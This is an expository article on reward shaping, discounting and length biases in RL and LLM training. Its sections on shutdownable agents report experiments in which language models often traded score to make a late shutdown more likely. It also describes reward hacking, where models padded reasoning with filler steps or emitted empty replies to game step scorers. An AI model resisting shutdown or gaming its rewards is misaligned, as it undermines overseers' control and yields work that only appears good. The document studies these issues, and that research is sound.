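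### Early deaths and persistent loops

On the lava task, shaping made more early runs end in lava. With the larger view, 23% of runs in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%. This fits the earlier calculation of the immediate shaping reward for stepping into lava. Lowering the potential of cells beside the lava didn't help, as 56% of early runs still ended in lava.

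The 20 agents with the one-sided bonus, none of which learned, looped in at least 99.7% of test runs when they followed their most probable actions. A run that timed out collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the same distance measure in potential-based form. Going back and forth between two neighboring cells can earn at most about 6.4 in 324 steps, so the agents must have found longer circuits that spend fewer steps turning. These agents also had the fewest early deaths, at 8%, so a low death rate alone is a poor sign of progress.

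Loops also appeared under exact shaping, where they can't be optimal. On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, and nearly all their training runs timed out. Reaching the goal has a much higher discounted return than standing still, so these two strategies were not nearly tied.

One possible explanation for the failed runs was that timing out gave the agent more undiscounted reward in total (2.51 to 2.77) than reaching the goal (2.11 to 2.14), because a negative potential gives a small reward on every step. To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at terminal states, which turns the small reward into a small penalty. Timing out then gave less shaping reward than reaching the goal, but two of ten agents still never learned, and the share of test runs with loops stayed about the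 same (47%, compared with 41% before). The learning score was also clearly below that of agents without shaping.

The reward per step therefore can't be the whole cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, which they did not test. The network that estimates values may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or the software's rescaling of rewards may distort the shaping.

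The researchers chose the shifted potential after seeing the first results, and they describe their findings on deaths and loops as exploratory. The study used two small tasks, ten runs per condition and the same PPO settings for every reward. The potentials came from a full map that the agent never saw, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of extra information. Even so, it shows that a designer can't infer from an agent's behavior which strategy has the higher return. An agent may keep circling because circling has the higher return, as with the one-sided bonus, or even though reaching the goal has a much higher return.

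### How a constant added to the potential changes learning

The shift of 1 failed to cure the loops, but in other settings a constant can decide whether an agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by looking at the first update in Q-learning. If every estimate starts at the same value Q₀, trying an action for the first time moves its estimate towards r + F + γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

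r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value repeats actions whose estimates rise and drops those whose estimates fall. Shaping therefore guides it from the start only if good steps raise their estimates and bad steps lower them. Adding a constant C to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for each step between such states by −(1 − γ)C, so the designer can choose C to shift these rewards up or down until they have this effect.

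The same constant leaves the two routes tied but affects whether the agent tries both. Suppose the potential equals the best achievable value of each state, so the first step of either route gives a total reward of 0. Suppose also that the agent's estimates start at 0 and each update removes half the error. If the designer lowers the potential by 1, either first step gives 0.1. The estimate of whichever route the agent tries first rises to 0.05, and the agent stays with it. If the designer raises the potential by 1, that estimate falls to −0.05 and the agent tries the other route.

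Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive learning can be to this. They trained a Q-learning agent on a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, so that every optimal action earned exactly 0 and every other action less. With starting estimates of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 0, it found a good route quickly but took much longer to settle, because an untried action had the same estimate as an optimal one. A starting value slightly below zero breaks that tie in favor of the optimal action. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its reasoning requires a negative number.)

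In a grid with a reward only at the goal, they then fixed the starting estimates at −1, 0 or 1 and shifted the potential instead. In each case, only the shift that matched the formula led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

With a reward of −1 on every step, the matching shift was less reliable. At γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of 0, the shift lowers the non-terminal potentials by 20. Because terminal potentials must stay at zero, the agent then gets an extra reward of 20 on any step that ends the run, even if the run ends by timing out. Some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier run had timed out.

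The approach also worked with neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, agents solved the task reliably only with no shift or with the shift that adds 1 to each step's reward, and that shift gave the best policies. In CartPole, where each step gives a reward of 1, agents with shifts that lowered the rewards or left them unchanged learned faster than agents without shaping, while those with shifts that raised the rewards failed. The formula is derived for value-based learners like these. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing their estimated values with a common starting value, which may be one reason shifting the potential did so little for the looping agents.

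### Whether a tie in return is a lack of preference

An agent whose strategies tie in return may still prefer one of them, because reward may not be its goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it generally isn't. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so it shapes the policy without necessarily becoming something the agent pursues.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens routines such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, its training still hasn't strengthened any habit of acting for the sake of the button. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the highest return don't show that the robot will learn to pursue reward, because they require the agent to explore everything, which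 no real-world agent does. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show this either, because if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that learn without a model of the world. Turner also calls reward shaping the most prominent exception to the common view that rewards express what the designer ultimately prefers.

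In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent does select for policies that collect high reward. If a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform one that simply tries to complete the task, so training should favor it over time. Christiano thinks incomplete exploration prevents this only if reward and task completion never differ in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that small differences between the two are hard to avoid, and each gives a slight advantage to a policy that reasons about reward.

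Steven Byrnes would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. After a few early successes, an agent might start pursuing the task, the reward or both, and one that pursues the task might later avoid experiences that would change its goal. Other pressures in training, such as regularization, could also outweigh a slight advantage in return.

Selection for high return can't separate two strategies with exactly the same return, so even on Christiano's view something else decides which one the agent learns. The two sides agree on this but differ over what happens when the tie breaks. If the agent pursues reward and knows that the direct strategy now yields a slightly higher return, it should switch. If training has only built up a habit of using the indirect strategy, the agent may keep using it until further training on the new rewards weakens the habit,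 which could take a long time when the difference in return is small.

Two strategies can tie under the reward function even if the trained agent prefers one of them. To find out whether it has a preference, the designer has to offer it the choice repeatedly and count how often it picks each strategy. An agent that always takes the indirect route in a tie has a firm preference that its reward function doesn't explain.

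### A reward for having no preference

Sometimes a designer wants the agent to have no preference between a short run and a long one. One reason is that an agent that can earn more in a longer run has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. They define preference by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

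An ordinary tie is too fragile for this purpose, because small changes break it and the agent may settle on one option by accident. Thornley and colleagues instead use a reward that depends on what the agent did in earlier runs. The agent plays a series of runs in the same environment and can't tell which run of the series it is in. In run i, collecting a coin of value c pays

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

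Here k is the number of run lengths available, N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, gives the best run of every length the same value before the first factor applies. That factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

In the two-route example, take a series of two runs with λ = 0.9, and suppose the agent collects everything it can on either route. The first run yields 1. The second yields 0.949 if the agent repeats its route and 1.054 if it switches. The agent can't observe which run it is in, so it can't plan to switch. It can only fix a probability p of taking the direct route in every run. The chance of taking different routes in the two runs is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so choosing between the routes with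 even odds gives the highest expected return.

Thornley and colleagues prove this for any series of more than one run. Every policy with the highest expected return chooses all available lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible for each length. They first note that the factor λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) is always positive, so collecting more within a run always raises the return. They then show that if an agent chooses one length more often than another, making the two probabilities equal raises the expected return.

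The rule was tested in small grids. In the main one, a run lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained on ordinary rewards learned to press the button almost every time. Ten agents trained on the new reward pressed it about half the time, then went for the best coin they could reach in the time they had. Their choice of length had an average entropy of 0.99 bits, where 1 bit means both lengths are equally likely, while the ordinary agents averaged 0.20. They collected 90% of what was available for the length they chose, and the ordinary agents collected 94%.

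### Why a small improvement doesn't decide the choice

If the two routes tie under an ordinary reward and the designer then makes the roundabout route 1% more valuable, that route becomes the only optimal choice, because an optimal agent ranks strategies by a single number, their expected return.

Under the new reward, m rises with the value of the best long run, so the best run of each length is still worth 1 and the optimal odds stay even. The choice is robust even without the division by m, since in the series of two runs a 1% improvement moves the optimal probability of the roundabout route only from 50% to 54.6%, and it takes an improvement of about 11% to make that route certain.

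In a longer series, an agent can keep using both routes despite a larger difference in their values. If it has taken the same route in every earlier run, then in the last of 64 runs it earns only 0.036 times that route's value by repeating it, but 27.6 times the other route's value by switching. When Thornley and colleagues trained agents on series without the division, the agents still had at least an 11% chance of choosing the less likely length, even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

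Philosophers call this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap and distinguish it from indifference. In one grid, the agents chose at random between a short run and a long run, each with a coin worth 1. In another, the long run's coin was worth 2 and the short run's was still worth 1, and the agents again chose at random. Yet when both runs were long, they consistently took the one with the better coin. An agent that was indifferent in the first two choices would have to be indifferent in the third. No assignment of one number to each run can produce all three patterns. However, Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so they have not yet shown the full pattern in a single agent.

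Choosing evenly between run lengths is also not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, since it might still resist half the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that real choices are rarely between certain lengths. They mostly change the odds of a longer or shorter run, and resisting shutdown takes time or resources. An agent with no preference between lengths has no reason to spend them on changing those odds. The paper compares this to an agent that fetches coffee. Training need not remove a random choice between two identical cups, but it would remove a habit of bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand one.

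### Larger agents and the cost of neutrality

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) applied the same reward to neural networks and tested them on new tasks. In unfamiliar grids, PPO agents trained on this reward chose between lengths with an average entropy of 0.75 bits, compared with 0 for agents trained on ordinary rewards. They also collected 11% more of what was available for their chosen length than the ordinary agents did. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the random choices may have prevented overfitting.

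*Towards shutdownable agents* also reports experiments that trained four language models on written choices between shutdown times. The order of the options had partly caused the first results, so the experiments were repeated, and the paper's October 2026 update gives the new figures. Average entropy on new tasks was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 with ordinary training.

The update also tests whether the models would accept lower scores to make a late shutdown more likely. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, where it would score 9. It can change the odds to 25% and 75%, but the effort lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent with no preference about when it is shut down should refuse, because its work would score lower in either case.

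Models trained with the new reward paid 5 to 20 percentage points less often than those given ordinary training, though all four still paid 66% to 93% of the time. When paying raised the expected score only slightly, the drop was 17 to 27 points, and two of the models refused more often than not. So the lack of preference carried over only partly to uncertain outcomes, and it showed most when there was little to gain.

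Thorstad (2026) objects to the goal itself in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that compares each run only with others of the same length ignores large improvements from a change in length as well as small ones. If the best short run is worth 1 and the best long run 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the long run improves. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one for this reason, and they plan to test how well such agents pursue goals when length isn't held fixed.

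Leaving out the division by m would reduce the loss, because a large enough difference in value could still determine the choice. But it would also give the agent a reason to seek the longer run when a longer run is worth the most.

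## Short and long answers in language-model training

Developers train language models to reason by having them write out their working and rewarding them if the final answer is correct. The state is the question plus everything written so far, each new token (a word or part of a word) is one step, and the reward comes on the last token. A long chain of reasoning that ends in the same correct answer as a short one is the indirect route. Unlike the detour in the two-route example, the extra steps may be the reason the answer is correct.

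### What a discount per token does

Like the two routes, correct answers of every length tie at γ = 1. Even a very small discount breaks the tie:

| Answer | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.9999995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.905 | 0.9995 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 0.368 | 0.995 |
| Wrong (penalty of 1), 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.905 | −0.9995 |
| Wrong (penalty of 1), 10,000 tokens | −1 | −0.368 | −0.995 |

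Discounting favors short correct answers, but it also makes a long wrong answer less costly than a short one. If the model is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs L, an answer of T tokens has an expected return of

γᵀ⁻¹[p − (1 − p)L]

The bracket is zero at p = L/(1 + L), where answers of every length have the same expected return. When p is lower, longer answers have a higher expected return even if the extra tokens add nothing. With L = 1, the threshold is 0.5. On a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, padding the answer from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens at γ = 0.9999 raises the expected return from −0.362 to −0.147. Giving wrong answers zero reward instead of a penalty removes this incentive.

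*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published methods, reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which means they don't discount. Developers who want shorter answers usually change the reward instead. One method in the survey gives zero reward to any answer over a token limit and lowers the limit during training. Correct answers under the limit still all get the same reward, whatever their length.

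### Experiments with discounting

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every reasoning token, and tunes γ to the lowest value that preserves training accuracy. It applies no discount for the tokens of the final answer or to a separate reward for correct formatting. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or left zeros off long numbers.

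Some of the results on test problems are:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 218 | 91.1% | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 328 | 24.8% | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 1,134 | 61.0% | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 1,060 | 35.7% | 708 |

The researchers tuned γ separately for each model and dataset, so the table shows results for carefully chosen discounts. In a sweep with a smaller model, they varied γ from 0.9999995 to 0.9999999. Lower values shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

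Such tiny discounts probably have an effect because of the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. With γ only 0.0000001 below 1, their returns differ by 0.0009, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into advantages of about +1 and −1. (A small constant in the divisor weakens the effect when the returns are very close.) If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the same difference in length changes the advantage by only 0.003, so the update depends mostly on correctness, and length matters much only when all the answers are correct.

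*Learning When to Think* (2026) notes that some methods apply the discount before GRPO standardizes the rewards and others apply it afterwards. This choice changes the advantages substantially, so training runs with the same reported γ can put very different pressure on length.

Much stronger discounting has hurt performance on tasks that need many steps. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained language-model agents to complete tasks in simulated phone and web applications, such as changing an alarm. A step here is a turn, in which the agent takes an action and sees the result. They compared γ = 0.95 per turn with γ = 1, using three training runs for each:

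| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The difference in accuracy for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between runs, but the differences for the other two models are larger. At γ = 0.95, ten extra turns reduce an early turn's credit for eventual success by 40%. Runs with the two smaller models were 9% and 20% shorter than with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard tasks, where the agent needed the extra turns.

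Discounting helped in a task where the fastest strategy is also the best. In *GEM* (2025), a model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and received feedback after each guess on whether the target was higher or lower. With a lower γ, the model moved towards binary search, which needs the fewest guesses. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reducing γ for the correctness reward made the model quickly abandon approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to a correct answer.

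### Length effects that come from the algorithm

Answers can also become longer or shorter when γ is 1 and the reward ignores length. The exact policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's advantage. Standard GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. Each token then has a weight of −0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 in one of 10,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages the short wrong answer ten times as strongly, while among correct answers it favors short ones.

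Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and tested a version of GRPO without it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition math, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both versions as the reward rose. Under standard GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly leveled off. The corrected version curbed this growth, and its wrong answers on the tests were much shorter. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

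The effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 GRPO training steps, wrong answers to grade-school problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones had stayed at 212. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, but in GSPO, a related algorithm, correct answers dominate the updates, so responses shrink.

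DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. *Cliff* (2026) adds up the advantages over all tokens and shows that the sum is positive only if correct answers are longer on average than wrong ones. Training with equal weights therefore reinforces any link between length and correctness that the model's answers already have. If each answer's total is instead divided by that answer's length, the sum is always zero, so this result doesn't contradict the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

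PPO can lengthen answers even when length does not affect return. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5 with γ = 1, so the returns were equal, but the answers still grew longer.

Their explanation starts from how PPO estimates advantages. PPO compares the final reward with the predicted value and passes the difference back through the answer, multiplying it by a factor λ for each token. With the usual λ of 0.95, the effects on all the tokens of a long answer add up to about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the difference. Common implementations then average over the tokens. If the predicted value was 0, the average is −0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000, so the longer answer again gets the milder correction.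 λ resembles a discount factor, but it is part of the algorithm and doesn't change what an answer is worth.

This explanation is incomplete, because once the model's value estimates have adjusted to −0.5, they match the outcome and training no longer favors longer answers. The main evidence for the explanation is that the training loss fell as answers grew longer, but averaging the loss over tokens would produce that pattern whatever caused the growth.

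Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, all advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty still influences training. This penalty discourages the model from departing from its original behavior, and Fatemi and colleagues think it is smaller for short answers. In both experiments every answer got the same reward, so the reward can't explain why one algorithm lengthened answers and the other shortened them.

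The KL penalty changes the return when it is part of the reward. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), the penalty is subtracted at every token, so longer answers have a lower return even at γ = 1. After the researchers added a length bonus to offset this, the model wrote longer and more detailed reasoning.

### Scores for each reasoning step

Some developers add a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. If the scores are positive and the return includes their sum, each extra step increases the return.

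In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on competition math with rewards for individual steps as well as correct answers. A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned a score of at most 1. The model learned to write many short steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146.42. Accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone, but 11.2% after one round of training with the added step scores.

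Three filler steps in that solution scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13, an average of 0.15. At that rate, 34 filler steps earn more than the reward of 5 for a correct answer. Ordinary discounting is far too weak to prevent this. A three-token filler step would earn 0.05 per token, 100 times the break-even reward of 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005 per token that the step-reward formula gives at γ = 0.9999.

A penalty of 0.05 per token would exactly cancel the reward for filler at γ = 1, but it can also make a correct solution score worse than writing nothing. Suppose a correct solution has five useful steps of 50 tokens, each scoring 0.95. Its return without the penalty is 5 + 4.75 = 9.75. The penalty on its 250 tokens is 12.5, which reduces the return to −2.75.

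A penalty of 0.15 per step instead of per token also cancels the reward for filler and leaves the correct solution with a return of 9. But if the model finds filler that scores 0.95, the penalty must rise to 0.95 per step to cancel it. On a hard problem where useful steps score only 0.6, each useful step would then lose 0.35, and a correct solution with 15 steps would have a return of −0.25. Gao and colleagues tested artificially padded solutions and found that a padded solution could still have a higher return than the original, whether they applied a constant penalty per step or normalized the step scores by length.

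*ERR+* (2026) rewards steps that reduce the model's uncertainty. Without an adjustment for length, long answers collect more reward regardless of quality, but dividing the reward by the number of tokens penalizes the longer reasoning that hard problems need. The paper divides by the logarithm of the length as a compromise.

Paying for the change in a score avoids having to choose a charge. Suppose a model estimates the chance of success at 0.2 before the first step and at 0.4, 0.7 and 1 after the next three. Inserting ten useless steps after the second one, which leave the estimate at 0.7, has these effects at γ = 1:

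| Solution | Sum of estimates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Three useful steps and ten useless ones | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The changes telescope, so the padded solution ties with the short one. Padding no longer pays, but it still costs nothing.

Ma and colleagues use this method with automatic checks instead of estimates. After each turn, the agent receives half the change in the share of checks passed, and it receives another 1 for full success at the end. The total reward depends on the final share, so partial success has some value. In an alarm task with three checks, the agent receives 0.333 for passing two and 1.5 for passing all three. If a failed attempt at all three leaves none passed, the attempt must succeed more than 22% of the time to have a higher expected reward than stopping at two. If only full success were rewarded, the attempt would be better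 at any chance of success above zero.

Gao and colleagues subtract in the opposite direction, so each step earns its own score minus the next step's. These rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. This repaired the damage but barely improved on training on correctness alone, with 30.7% accuracy compared with 30.6%. Adding a cap that gives most acceptable steps zero reward raised accuracy to 31.4%.

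Another option is to use the lowest step score as the return, instead of the sum. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on scores for each reasoning step, some of them negative. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The model had learned to write high-scoring steps that discussed the problem and to leave out the solution. With the lowest score, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and average accuracy on five math tests rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

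Adding steps to an answer can never raise its lowest score, so this rule doesn't reward padding, but it can favor answers that say almost nothing. After 270 training steps, the model began to give replies such as "Thank you", or no reply at all, and the scoring model rated these highly. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

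In another run by Cheng and colleagues, the answer checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive answers as correct. The correctness reward gave these answers full marks regardless of length, and training collapsed within five updates.

### When the longer answer is better

Extra reasoning is a detour only if it doesn't make a correct answer more likely. If wrong answers earn zero and γ is 1, a longer answer has the higher return whenever it is more likely to be correct. At γ = 0.9999, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of success by 10.5% of its current value to offset the discounting, for example from 50% to 55.3%. At γ = 0.9999995, an increase from 50% to 50.03% is enough.

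One reasoning model that Fatemi and colleagues examined used an average of 3,518 tokens for correct answers to a set of math problems and 11,519 for wrong ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the extra tokens help or hurt accuracy, because hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more errors.

Better evidence comes from training a model to write less and testing it again on the same questions. Fatemi and colleagues trained this model further with PPO on eight math problems that it could sometimes solve. They then selected versions with short answers and reasonable accuracy:

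| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but the whole increase came from the science questions. On the three math tests, answers became 44% to 63% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Most of the removed reasoning was therefore unnecessary for these problems, though the small losses suggest that some of it helped.
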